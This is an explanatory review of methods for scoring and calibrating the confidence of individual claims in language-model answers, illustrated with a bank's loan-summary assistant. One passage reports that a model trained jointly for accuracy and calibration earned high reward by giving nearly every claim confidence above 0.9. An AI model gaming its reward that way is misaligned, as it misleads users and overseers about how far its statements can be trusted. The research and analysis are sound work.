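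| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.17–0.29 |
| Model's stated confidence in each claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.06–0.28 |
| Entailment of whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.13–0.22 |

Across the ten combinations of model and question set, entailment had the highest AUROC in three and was within 0.01 of the best method in the other seven. Some of the other graph measures had an ECE above 0.6, which makes them useless as probabilities. Even the entailment scores differed from the actual accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points on average, so the 0.5 for "no other debts" doesn't mean a 50% chance that the statement is true. The next section covers how to convert such scores into probabilities.

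Sentences were harder to score than claims because a typical sentence contained about five claims and counted as wrong if any part lacked support. Only 35–58% of sentences were fully correct.

Questions were the exception and usually worked better for sentences than for claims. Bouchard and colleagues explain this with the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the question "What was her profession?" has several right answers, and a model that gives different ones each time appears uncertain. Asking instead whether she was an actor would reveal the answer.

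Stated confidence may rank higher with newer models, as it did for whole answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Ranking claims within one answer

The AUROC figures in the table pool claims from many answers, but the officer needs to rank claims within a single summary. Suppose a model writes two biographies of ten claims each. It gets nine claims right about a famous person and scores all ten at 0.9, then gets one right about an obscure person and scores all ten at 0.4. The AUROC over all 20 claims is 0.90. Within each biography it is 0.5, so the scores don't help find the errors in either one.

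*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) measured both kinds of ranking for more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used tasks in which a program can compute every part of the right answer, such as each number in the product of two matrices. Within a single answer, the AUROC for individual parts was often between 0.45 and 0.7.

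They tested token probabilities and stated confidence, not entailment, so the simple method might do better. Unlike Bouchard and colleagues, they found that larger units were easier to rank, with whole lines of an answer doing better than single numbers. The scores and tasks were different, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other, but they do mean that smaller units aren't always better.

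Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but their confidence rankings worse, with AUROC falling by about 23%. A bank that switches to a reasoning model may therefore get fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to find.

### Correct claims lost by deleting doubtful ones

Software can delete the lowest-scoring claims and have a model rewrite the answer from the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues did this to the biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%.

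They do not report how much correct content the filter removed, but it follows from the percentages. Of 100 claims, 72 were correct at the start. The filter kept 50, of which about 45 were correct, so it removed about 23 wrong claims and 27 correct ones, more than a third of the correct content.

Jiang and colleagues reduced this loss by using claims from several sampled answers instead of one. Closeness kept 70% more true claims than the best older score when the filter was strict enough that 95% of the remaining claims were true.

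In a loan summary, the bank should keep a doubtful statement and mark it as doubtful rather than delete it. If the software removed "no other debts", the summary would not mention debts, and the officer might take that to mean there were none. Bouchard and colleagues make the similar point that a filtered answer seems more confident, and the reader can't see what the model was unsure about. Their open-source toolkit, uqlm, therefore also returns the original answer and the score of every claim, including the deleted ones.

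### Claims that lose their context or repeat an error

The splitting is fairly reliable. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. One claim misstated the original, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and three claims were missing. In the loan summary, "no other debts" could cause the second problem, because it means no debts apart from the loan the applicant wants, and the splitter has to write that out. Conditions are riskier. If "can afford the loan if the annual bonus continues" becomes "can afford the loan", the software scores a claim the assistant never made.

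Splitting can also count one error several times. In the instructions to the splitting model, a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins is split into eight claims. Three are that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the first were false, the other two would be false as well.

Errors can also cause further errors. Amit and colleagues found that when 15% of the earlier parts of an answer were wrong, only about half of the later parts were right. To check whether hard questions alone explained this, they altered earlier parts of the models' answers in a task that translates DNA letters by a fixed rule. Inserting errors made the next letter less likely to be right, and correcting errors made it more likely, though the effect was smaller.

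### Two imperfect judges

One judge decides whether a new answer supports a claim. If that judge doesn't recognise "owes nothing elsewhere" as support for "no other debts", the claim's confidence score is too low. Another judge decides whether the claim counts as correct in the test.

In the CVS Health study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second judge and compared each claim with a Wikipedia article. It was told to reject anything the article didn't support, so a true fact missing from it counted as an error. GPT-4o regraded 400 claims from each of four models and agreed with Gemini on 89–92% of them. Agreement on sentences was lower, at 82–85%. Gemini had also written some of the answers, but the graders agreed about as often on those as on GPT-4o's answers, so there was little sign that Gemini favoured its own work.

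Because about one grade in ten is in dispute, small differences between methods mean little. Amit and colleagues warn of a worse problem. When the grader and the confidence score share a bias, a method can appear better than its rivals because it makes the same mistakes as the grader. They avoided this by using tasks that need no grader because a program can compute the answers, but few business documents allow this.

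### IUQ: questioning the model about its own claims

One false claim can make a whole answer wrong and still get a fairly high score. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer who designs cars. Llama 3.3 described him as an Irish architect and invented a firm, a tower and two awards for him. All 11 claims were false. Three of the five samples also described him as an architect, so that claim had an entailment score of 0.6.

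IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification) tries to expose such inventions by having the model answer questions about each claim separately, without seeing its earlier answer. The model writes up to three questions per claim, answers each several times, and estimates how far the answers contradict that claim and the ones before it. When asked for Byrne's profession, Llama answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It rated these answers as 50%, 100% and 100% contradictory, which gave the claim a faithfulness score of 0.17 out of 1. IUQ combines this score with the entailment score and also lowers the confidence in later claims, an effect that fades as the text goes on.

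The table gives the average AUROC over six models, or five for the token-based scores, which were not available for GPT-4o.

| Method | Biographies | Other encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based scores | 0.62–0.65 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Claim-response entailment | 0.833 | 0.723 |
| Closeness in the graph | 0.841 | 0.714 |
| IUQ | 0.864 | 0.740 |

The gain over simple entailment is small, and each column covers only 50 subjects. For GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, IUQ did no better than the graph method on biographies. These results fit with the CVS Health study, in which questions performed poorly. Questions give a weak score by themselves, but they can add some information to entailment.

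IUQ measures whether a model maintains its claims, which it can do even when they are false. IUQ also has more stages at which a model can make a mistake, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that these mistakes may go unnoticed.

### SpanUQ: scoring stretches of text in one pass

*SpanUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no repeated sampling once it is trained. A small network, called a probe, reads a language model's activations, marks each stretch of text that could be right or wrong by itself, and gives it an uncertainty score. In the loan summary, the probe could highlight the words "no other debts" in place. It adds less than 3% to the model's running time.

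Training the probe did require extra answers. The model wrote 20 for each of 20,000 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each one supported, contradicted or omitted each claim. The probe learned to predict the share of answers that contradicted a claim, not counting those that omitted it. For the debts in the ten loan summaries, that share would be three out of eight, or 0.375.

SpanUQ reached an AUROC of 0.908–0.944 on five open-weight models. This figure measures how well the probe predicts disagreement among samples, not how well it detects falsehoods, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.67–0.80 that the best methods reached in the CVS Health study.

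A check by five people is a better guide. They compared 2,000 stretches of text with outside sources and found 18.6% of them wrong. Removing the 20% that the probe rated most uncertain cut the error rate to 10.5%, which implies that about half of the removed text was correct.

In the same check, statements that the samples mostly supported were still wrong 8.6% of the time. Because these statements were so common, they contained about 39% of all the errors.

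A bank that rents a closed model can't use SpanUQ, because the probe needs the model's activations. The probe also has to be trained separately for each model. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) needs less access because it scores claims from token probabilities. In the paper's example, it picks out the one false claim among nine, a wrong price, while an older token-based method also flags several correct claims.

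### The cost in extra model calls

For an answer with 25 claims, the main methods in the CVS Health study need the following:

| Method | Extra calls to a language model | Comparisons by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment, ten samples | 11 | 250 |
| Graph-based, ten samples | 31 | 750 |
| One question per claim, six answers each | 176 | 125 |

The comparisons take little compute. The entailment comparisons took about 2.5 hours on one modest GPU for a set of 400 or 500 answers, or roughly 20 seconds per answer. The bank would need more compute to generate the new samples, but five would do almost as well as ten. In the study, going from one sample to three raised AUROC by 0.05–0.07, but going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

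Using a large model for the comparisons takes much more computation. In the IUQ experiments, writing five answers took about 1,300 tokens on average, and checking which claims they supported took about 136,000. Fan and colleagues report that IUQ used 47% more tokens in total than the graph method, but both totals include grading the claims against Wikipedia, which a bank would not do in daily use. Based on their figures, the increase without grading is about 80%.

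Questions about a loan file would take even more computation, because the model cannot answer them from memory. With four claims, three questions per claim and three answers per question, it would have to read the 21,400-token file 36 more times, or about 770,000 tokens. Writing five new summaries would require reading 107,000 tokens.

### Facts from memory, not from a loan file

Most of these tests require the model to recall encyclopedic facts. Bouchard and colleagues chose the science and geography subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, and warn that results may differ for less familiar subjects. Two-thirds of SpanUQ's prompts are web searches and trivia questions, and the rest are mainly requests for biographies and explanations. None of the main tests involves summarising a business document.

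Agreement among samples may work less well on a loan file, because a model that overlooks page 11 in one sample may overlook it in all of them. But the bank has the source, so it can build a grounding check by using the entailment formula with the pages of the loan file instead of the new summaries. This would be harder for "no other debts" than for the salary, because no single page can prove that a debt doesn't exist.

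Judgements are largely missing too. The CVS Health study removed claims that a model classed as subjective, because nobody could grade them against an article. If the assistant called the applicant's income "stable", the study's rules might exclude the claim. Forecasts such as "the applicant will be able to repay" are even harder to grade. Ten summaries may all agree on one, but the bank will need years of repayment records to learn whether such forecasts are reliable.

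## Turning claim scores into reliable probabilities

To turn claim scores, such as the 0.5 for "no other debts", into probabilities, the bank needs to measure how often claims with a given score are correct, using claims its staff have already checked. The resulting probabilities can be accurate on average but far off for some groups of customers, or after a change to the model. Converting the scores also does little to help an officer find the false claim.

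*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for turning claim scores into probabilities. The results vary so much between models and questions that a bank would have to test any method on its own files before relying on it.

### A score from repetition and verification

The method has GPT-4o mini split an answer into claims of at most 15 words and then scores each claim *c*:

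$$\mathrm{conf}(c) = \alpha\,\mathrm{freq}(c) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{ver}(c)$$

Here freq is the share of newly sampled answers that contain the claim, and ver measures how strongly a verifier supports it. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the verifier outputs its confidence in words, which software converts to numbers. "Medium" becomes 0.5, "high" 0.7 and "very high" 1.0. For most of the open-weight models, ver is the claim's length-corrected token probability. The weight α is between 0 and 1.

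Suppose five of ten new summaries contain "no other debts" and the verifier's confidence is "high", which counts as 0.7. With α at 0.5, the claim scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. The score would be 0.5 with α at 1, where only repetition counts, and 0.7 with α at 0, where only the verifier counts.

Abbasli and colleagues used separate questions to tune α for each model and question set where they could, and otherwise set it to 0. A typical answer takes about six model calls to write, split and verify, plus the repeated samples if α is above 0.

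### Temperature and Platt scaling

The next step adjusts the scores to fit claims that someone has checked. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both do this through the log-odds of a score *p*, written logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability:

$$p_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{T}\right) \qquad p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(p) + b\bigr)$$

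A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 2 to 1, or 0.67. Values of *T* above 1 pull every score towards 0.5, which helps if the scores are overconfident, and values below 1 push scores away from 0.5. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by *a* and then adds *b*, so it can also raise or lower all the scores together. Software fits *T*, or *a* and *b*, to the checked claims.

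The table applies both formulas to invented scores for the loan summary.

| Claim | Original score | Temperature scaling, *T* = 2 | Platt scaling, *a* = 0.5, *b* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns €5,200 a month | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Wants €240,000 over 25 years | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Same employer since 2019 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| No other debts | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged whatever the value of *T*. If only 38% of the claims with that score are true, temperature scaling can't correct the error, but Platt scaling can. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) compared the two on models that revise code. Temperature scaling gave an ECE up to 0.19 higher than Platt scaling in some settings, but a lower ECE in others.

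Neither formula can change a score of exactly 0 or 1, because its log-odds are infinite. This matters for scores based on repetition, since a claim that appears in all ten new summaries scores 1.0. The bank could lower such scores to 0.99 before scaling, or fit the curve to the score itself instead of its log-odds.

### Results on trivia and on common misconceptions

Abbasli and colleagues tested on 1,500 ordinary trivia questions and half of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which are built around popular misconceptions and false premises. Each cell in the table gives the ECE for trivia, then for TruthfulQA. The first three methods score the whole answer by its length-corrected token probability.

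| Model | No scaling | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Claim-level method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 / 0.386 | 0.045 / 0.154 | 0.013 / 0.363 | 0.200 / 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 / 0.241 | 0.042 / 0.057 | 0.010 / 0.176 | 0.123 / 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 / 0.187 | 0.044 / 0.066 | 0.142 / 0.363 | 0.126 / 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 / 0.277 | 0.096 / 0.118 | 0.232 / 0.366 | 0.006 / 0.412 |

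The claim-level method did best with GPT-4o on trivia, where its ECE was 0.006, about one-sixteenth of the ECE with temperature scaling. On misconceptions, its ECE for the same model was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. Temperature scaling was the best of the four methods on misconceptions for every model in the table.

The paper's table contradicts its claim that scaling and the claim-level method both gave substantially lower ECE on trivia than unscaled scores for every model. The claim-level method had a higher ECE than unscaled scores for both Mistral and Llama, with Llama's rising from 0.046 to 0.200. Platt scaling raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.090 to 0.232. A well-fitted Platt curve should rarely do so much harm on questions like those it was fitted on, so the fitting may have gone wrong.

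GPT-4o's two results for the claim-level method also come from different scores. The method used only repetition on trivia (α = 1) and only the verifier on misconceptions (α = 0). The difference in ECE, 0.006 versus 0.412, may therefore be due as much to the scores as to the questions. The 0.006 was also partly luck, since the same setting had an ECE of 0.022 on the questions used for tuning.

Abbasli and colleagues explain the 0.412 by saying that GPT-4o confidently states false claims, but their other figures for this test suggest underconfidence. GPT-4o's average error rate as low-scoring answers were gradually left out was only 0.002. Leaving out those answers can't explain such a low rate, because the scores ranked answers worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.370. The grading almost certainly counted nearly every answer as correct, which would mean that the confidence scores were too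 low. That would be surprising on questions written to provoke false answers, and the grading may have been too lenient.

The study provides little evidence about current models or long documents. Its models date from 2023 to early 2025, and its questions are mostly short, with three to six claims in a typical answer.

### Scaling keeps the claims in the same order

As long as *T* and *a* are positive, both formulas turn a higher score into a higher probability, so scaling doesn't change the order of the claims. In the loan example, the claim about debts ranks lowest before and after scaling, and an officer who starts with the lowest-scoring claim would check it first either way. If the original scores had ranked that claim highest, it would still rank highest after scaling.

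Scaling changes how many claims fall below a fixed threshold. If the officer had to check every claim scoring below 0.8, she would check one using the original scores, two after temperature scaling and all four after Platt scaling. Good calibration therefore helps the bank decide how many claims to check, but not which to check first.

In GPT-4o's trivia results, the claim-level method had by far the lowest ECE, but it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones less reliably than the unscaled token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.623 compared with 0.765. Its Brier score was also worse, at 0.208 compared with 0.163.

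Rescaling the same scores with temperature or Platt scaling should not change AUROC, and GPT-4o's stayed at exactly 0.765 under both methods. AUROC did change in a few other rows of the study. For example, Llama's AUROC on trivia fell from 0.532 to 0.495 after Platt scaling. Those figures may contain a mistake or come from different answers.

To improve the ranking, the bank needs new information about each claim, such as a comparison with the loan file.

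### Conformal prediction: a cut-off with a known error rate

Instead of estimating a probability for each claim, the bank could look for a cut-off score above which claims are safe to accept. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing such a cut-off from checked examples. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to claims, keeping only those above the cut-off. The user sets how often everything kept must be correct, and the method guarantees that rate.

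Suppose the bank's staff have checked every claim in 99 loan summaries, and the bank wants all the kept claims to be correct in at least 90% of new summaries. For each checked summary, the software records the highest score of any false claim, or zero if there is none. Any cut-off at or above that score would have removed every error from the summary. The disputed summary's recorded score is 0.5, the score of its only false claim.

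The software then sorts the 99 numbers and picks one by its position *k*. For *n* checked summaries and an allowed error rate α (unrelated to the weight α above), the position is:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 summaries and an error rate of 0.1, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest number. If that number is 0.82, the software keeps only claims that score above 0.82.

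The proof depends on a new summary's highest-scoring false claim, which nobody has identified yet. If the new summary resembles the 99 checked ones, that claim's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined order. In 90 of those positions, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the cut-off removes every false claim.

The guarantee holds however poor the claim scores are, but with poor scores the cut-off removes more true claims. With the scores from the repeated summaries in the previous section, a cut-off of 0.82 keeps the salary and the requested loan, which both scored 1.0. It removes the false claim about debts, but also the true claim about the employer, which scored 0.8. If high-scoring claims are often false, the cut-off may be so high that it removes every claim, leaving an empty summary that counts as correct because it contains no false claims.

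If the bank marks doubtful claims instead of deleting them, the officer will know that all the unmarked claims are correct in about nine summaries out of ten.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three sets, and checked the claims by hand. They scored each claim by how often it appeared in five new answers. On biographies, fewer than a third of GPT-4's original answers were entirely correct. The method raised this share to about 80% by removing around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims, and on mathematics problems it achieved a similar gain by removing a tenth.

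The 90% is an average over many possible sets of checked summaries. A bank that checks one set and keeps using the same cut-off may get a somewhat different rate. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, using one half to set the cut-off and the other to test it, the rate varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With 99 checked summaries, the true rate would typically be within three points of 90%. With fewer than nine, the method can't guarantee 90% unless it removes every claim.

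A single cut-off can also remove many true claims because it depends on the worst false claim in each answer. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the other claims too. It multiplies the claims' estimated probabilities, starting with the highest, and keeps claims until the product falls below a threshold. For the loan summary's probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.54, so a threshold of 0.85 would keep the first three claims and remove the one about debts. The method sets the threshold on checked examples, separately for each group of questions, and combines probabilities from several language models. Noh and colleagues report that it kept substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods at the same target.

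### Averages that hide errors in some groups

A score can be well calibrated overall but misleading for a minority. Suppose 90% of the bank's applicants are employees and 10% are self-employed. Among claims that score 0.9, 92% of those about employees are correct, but only 72% of those about self-employed applicants are. The average is 90%, so the scores look perfectly calibrated, but officers will trust the summaries of self-employed applicants too much.

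In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) measured this effect in biographies that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B wrote about 8,541 people. They sorted the people into 77 overlapping groups by characteristics such as sex, nationality and the number of facts about the person in the Wikidata database. They fitted the scaling on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest.

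Their measure is the average squared gap between score and accuracy. After Platt scaling of repetition scores, the worst group's error was about 263 times the overall error for Llama and 198 times for Mistral. These ratios sound more dramatic than they are because the gaps are squared. Taking square roots gives a typical gap in percentage points:

| Biographies by | Scaling | Gap, everyone | Gap, worst group |
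|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 57 | 65 |
| Llama 2 7B | Platt | 1.5 | 24 |
| Llama 2 7B | Platt with groups | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 55 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | Platt | 1.7 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | Platt with groups | 1.1 | 7.0 |

A gap of 24 points still makes a score useless as a probability. The groups that gained most from the correction were all people with few facts in Wikidata, probably because the models' training data contained less about them.

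The correction in the table adds a term for each group to the Platt formula:

$$p' = \sigma\Bigl(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 f(x) + \sum_{g}\lambda_g\, g(x)\Bigr)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the claim's score, and *g*(*x*) is 1 if the claim belongs to group *g* and 0 otherwise. Software fits the weights λ on the checked claims. If claims about self-employed applicants are wrong more often than their scores imply, their group gets a negative weight. Liu and Wu also tested a method that repeatedly finds the group and score range with the largest error and shifts those scores by the average error. This method also reduced the worst errors, but less than the formula did.

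In the study, the groups describe the person, so all the claims in one biography belong to the same groups. The formula therefore raises or lowers them together and leaves their order unchanged. A bank could group claims by type instead. If its staff find that statements about having no debts are wrong unusually often, a negative weight for that group could move "no other debts" below the other claims in a summary.

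Conformal cut-offs have the same weakness. Liu and Wu found that the share of biographies with only correct claims matched the target almost exactly overall, but missed it by up to ten percentage points on average across groups. With one method and a target of 90%, the error for biographies of people with the fewest Wikidata facts was 5.6 points for Llama and 6.6 for Mistral. Adding group information reduced these errors to 1.7 and 1.2 points, but slightly increased the error for some other groups.

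These corrections need many checked examples. Liu and Wu could fit theirs on almost 7,000 biographies because a language model did the checking. A bank whose staff do the checking might manage a few hundred loan files, enough for a handful of broad groups but not for 77. The bank also has to know in advance which groups to look at.

### Guarantees after a change of model or settings

Conformal prediction assumes that new questions and answers are exchangeable with the checked ones, which means they are similar enough that shuffling the two together would make no statistical difference. The bank breaks this assumption if it checks 99 summaries of salaried employees' files and then uses the resulting cut-off for companies. Switching models may also break it. Studies from 2026 show how much such changes matter.

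Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the questions and the trained model the same and changed only how the model ran. They tested eight small models on multiple-choice and classification tasks, using 12 combinations of three numerical precision levels and four temperatures. Here the conformal method returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

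On a difficult multiple-choice test, with 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when the researchers had chosen the cut-off under the same configuration. With cut-offs from the other configurations, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%. The effect varied widely, and in some cases the sets contained the right option more often than the target rate. A bank therefore can't correct for a change in configuration by lowering the coverage it expects by a fixed amount.

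This is a practical problem for a bank that rents its model, because the provider can change the numerical precision without changing the model's name. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest finding a cut-off for every configuration that might be in use and applying the most cautious one. This restores the guarantee for those configurations, but the bank would have to be able to identify and test them all, and its results would be less informative.

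In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the claim filter itself in a setting closer to the loan assistant, where models received a reference text with each question. When they set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 but applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of answers with only correct claims could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems. Some scoring methods still met the target, but only by removing many more true claims.

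Chen and colleagues also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Adding false claims to the checked examples too could restore the guarantee, but only if there were enough of them. With 25% false claims added to both the examples and the test, the filter met its target partly by returning many more empty answers.

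They found that using a small model to judge whether the reference text supported a claim worked at least as well as asking a large language model for a confidence score, and took less than a hundredth of the computation. This is encouraging for a bank on a small budget, and it supports checking the loan summary's claims against the pages of the file.

A cut-off can also fail by becoming too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that declines to answer when it can't meet its error target. When the researchers moved it from one set of open-ended questions to another, it declined them all. On multiple-choice tests, they could adapt it by adding checked examples from the new test. With fewer than 50 examples, it still answered no questions. It answered 27.7% with 50 examples and 70.4% with 500.

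Further training can cause the same trouble before anyone notices a fall in accuracy. *Continual Calibration* (2026) recommends keeping a small set of checked examples for each task and recomputing the cut-offs after every update. That works well if the bank updates the model itself, but a bank that rents its model won't always know when it has been updated. It would be wise for that bank to rerun its checked files at regular intervals and whenever it changes the prompt template. The bank should also log the scaling formula or cut-off in use next to each score. Otherwise, an auditor could not tell what a score of 0.8 meant on the day of the loan decision.

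Ordinary scaling is no safer than conformal prediction. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration commonly gets worse when new data differ from the data used for fitting. A buyer may expect more from conformal prediction because it comes with a mathematical proof, but the proof doesn't apply when its assumption is violated.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to list the claims in an answer and give each a confidence score, whereas the methods above leave the model unchanged. Unlike scaling, training can change which claims get the lowest scores.

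Their method, CURE, has three main stages. First, the model learns the format from examples and learns to write relevant, verifiable claims. It then learns from pairs of answers that contain the same claims but different confidence scores. To make each pair, software checks the claims against web searches and a larger model corrects the scores, assigning more than 0.8 to supported claims, about 0.5 to unclear ones and almost zero to unsupported ones. Training rewards the model for preferring the corrected version. In the last stage, the model learns to make more correct claims, and training excludes the parts of the text that express confidence.

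Liu and Wang separated these stages because training for accuracy and calibration together worked poorly. As the model improved, most of its claims were correct, so it could get a high reward by assigning high confidence to every claim. About 95% of its confidence scores were above 0.9. On FactBench, a set of questions that often lead models to make false statements, the best version of joint training had an AUROC of 0.621, compared with 0.667 for the separate stages.

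The trained version of Llama 3.1 8B was much more accurate than the original. The share of correct claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, which requires detailed answers of several paragraphs, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Part of the gain probably comes from the system dropping claims with a stated confidence below 0.8. On a separate test, however, its answers still covered about as many of the expected facts as the original model's.

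The confidence scores improved less consistently. AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench and from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact. On biographies it fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676, and the ECE worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang explain that the original model made many mistakes on biographies and was unsure about nearly everything, which gave it a low ECE. They therefore consider AUROC the better measure, but a bank that reads the scores as probabilities would be worse off with the higher ECE.

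The method also worked on Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, raising its FactBench accuracy from 53.2% to 80.4% and its AUROC from 0.512, close to guessing, to 0.661. At that level, a false claim still gets a higher score than a true one about a third of the time. The repetition scores in the CVS Health study had somewhat higher AUROCs on biographies (0.72–0.79), but that study used larger models and different grading. The trained model has the advantage of producing confidence estimates as it writes, without generating ten extra answers.

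Liu and Wang tested only these two small models, on questions answered from memory. A bank could retrain an open-weight model that it runs itself this way, but not a closed model that it rents. It would need training examples based on loan files, because it can't verify through a web search that an applicant has no other debts.
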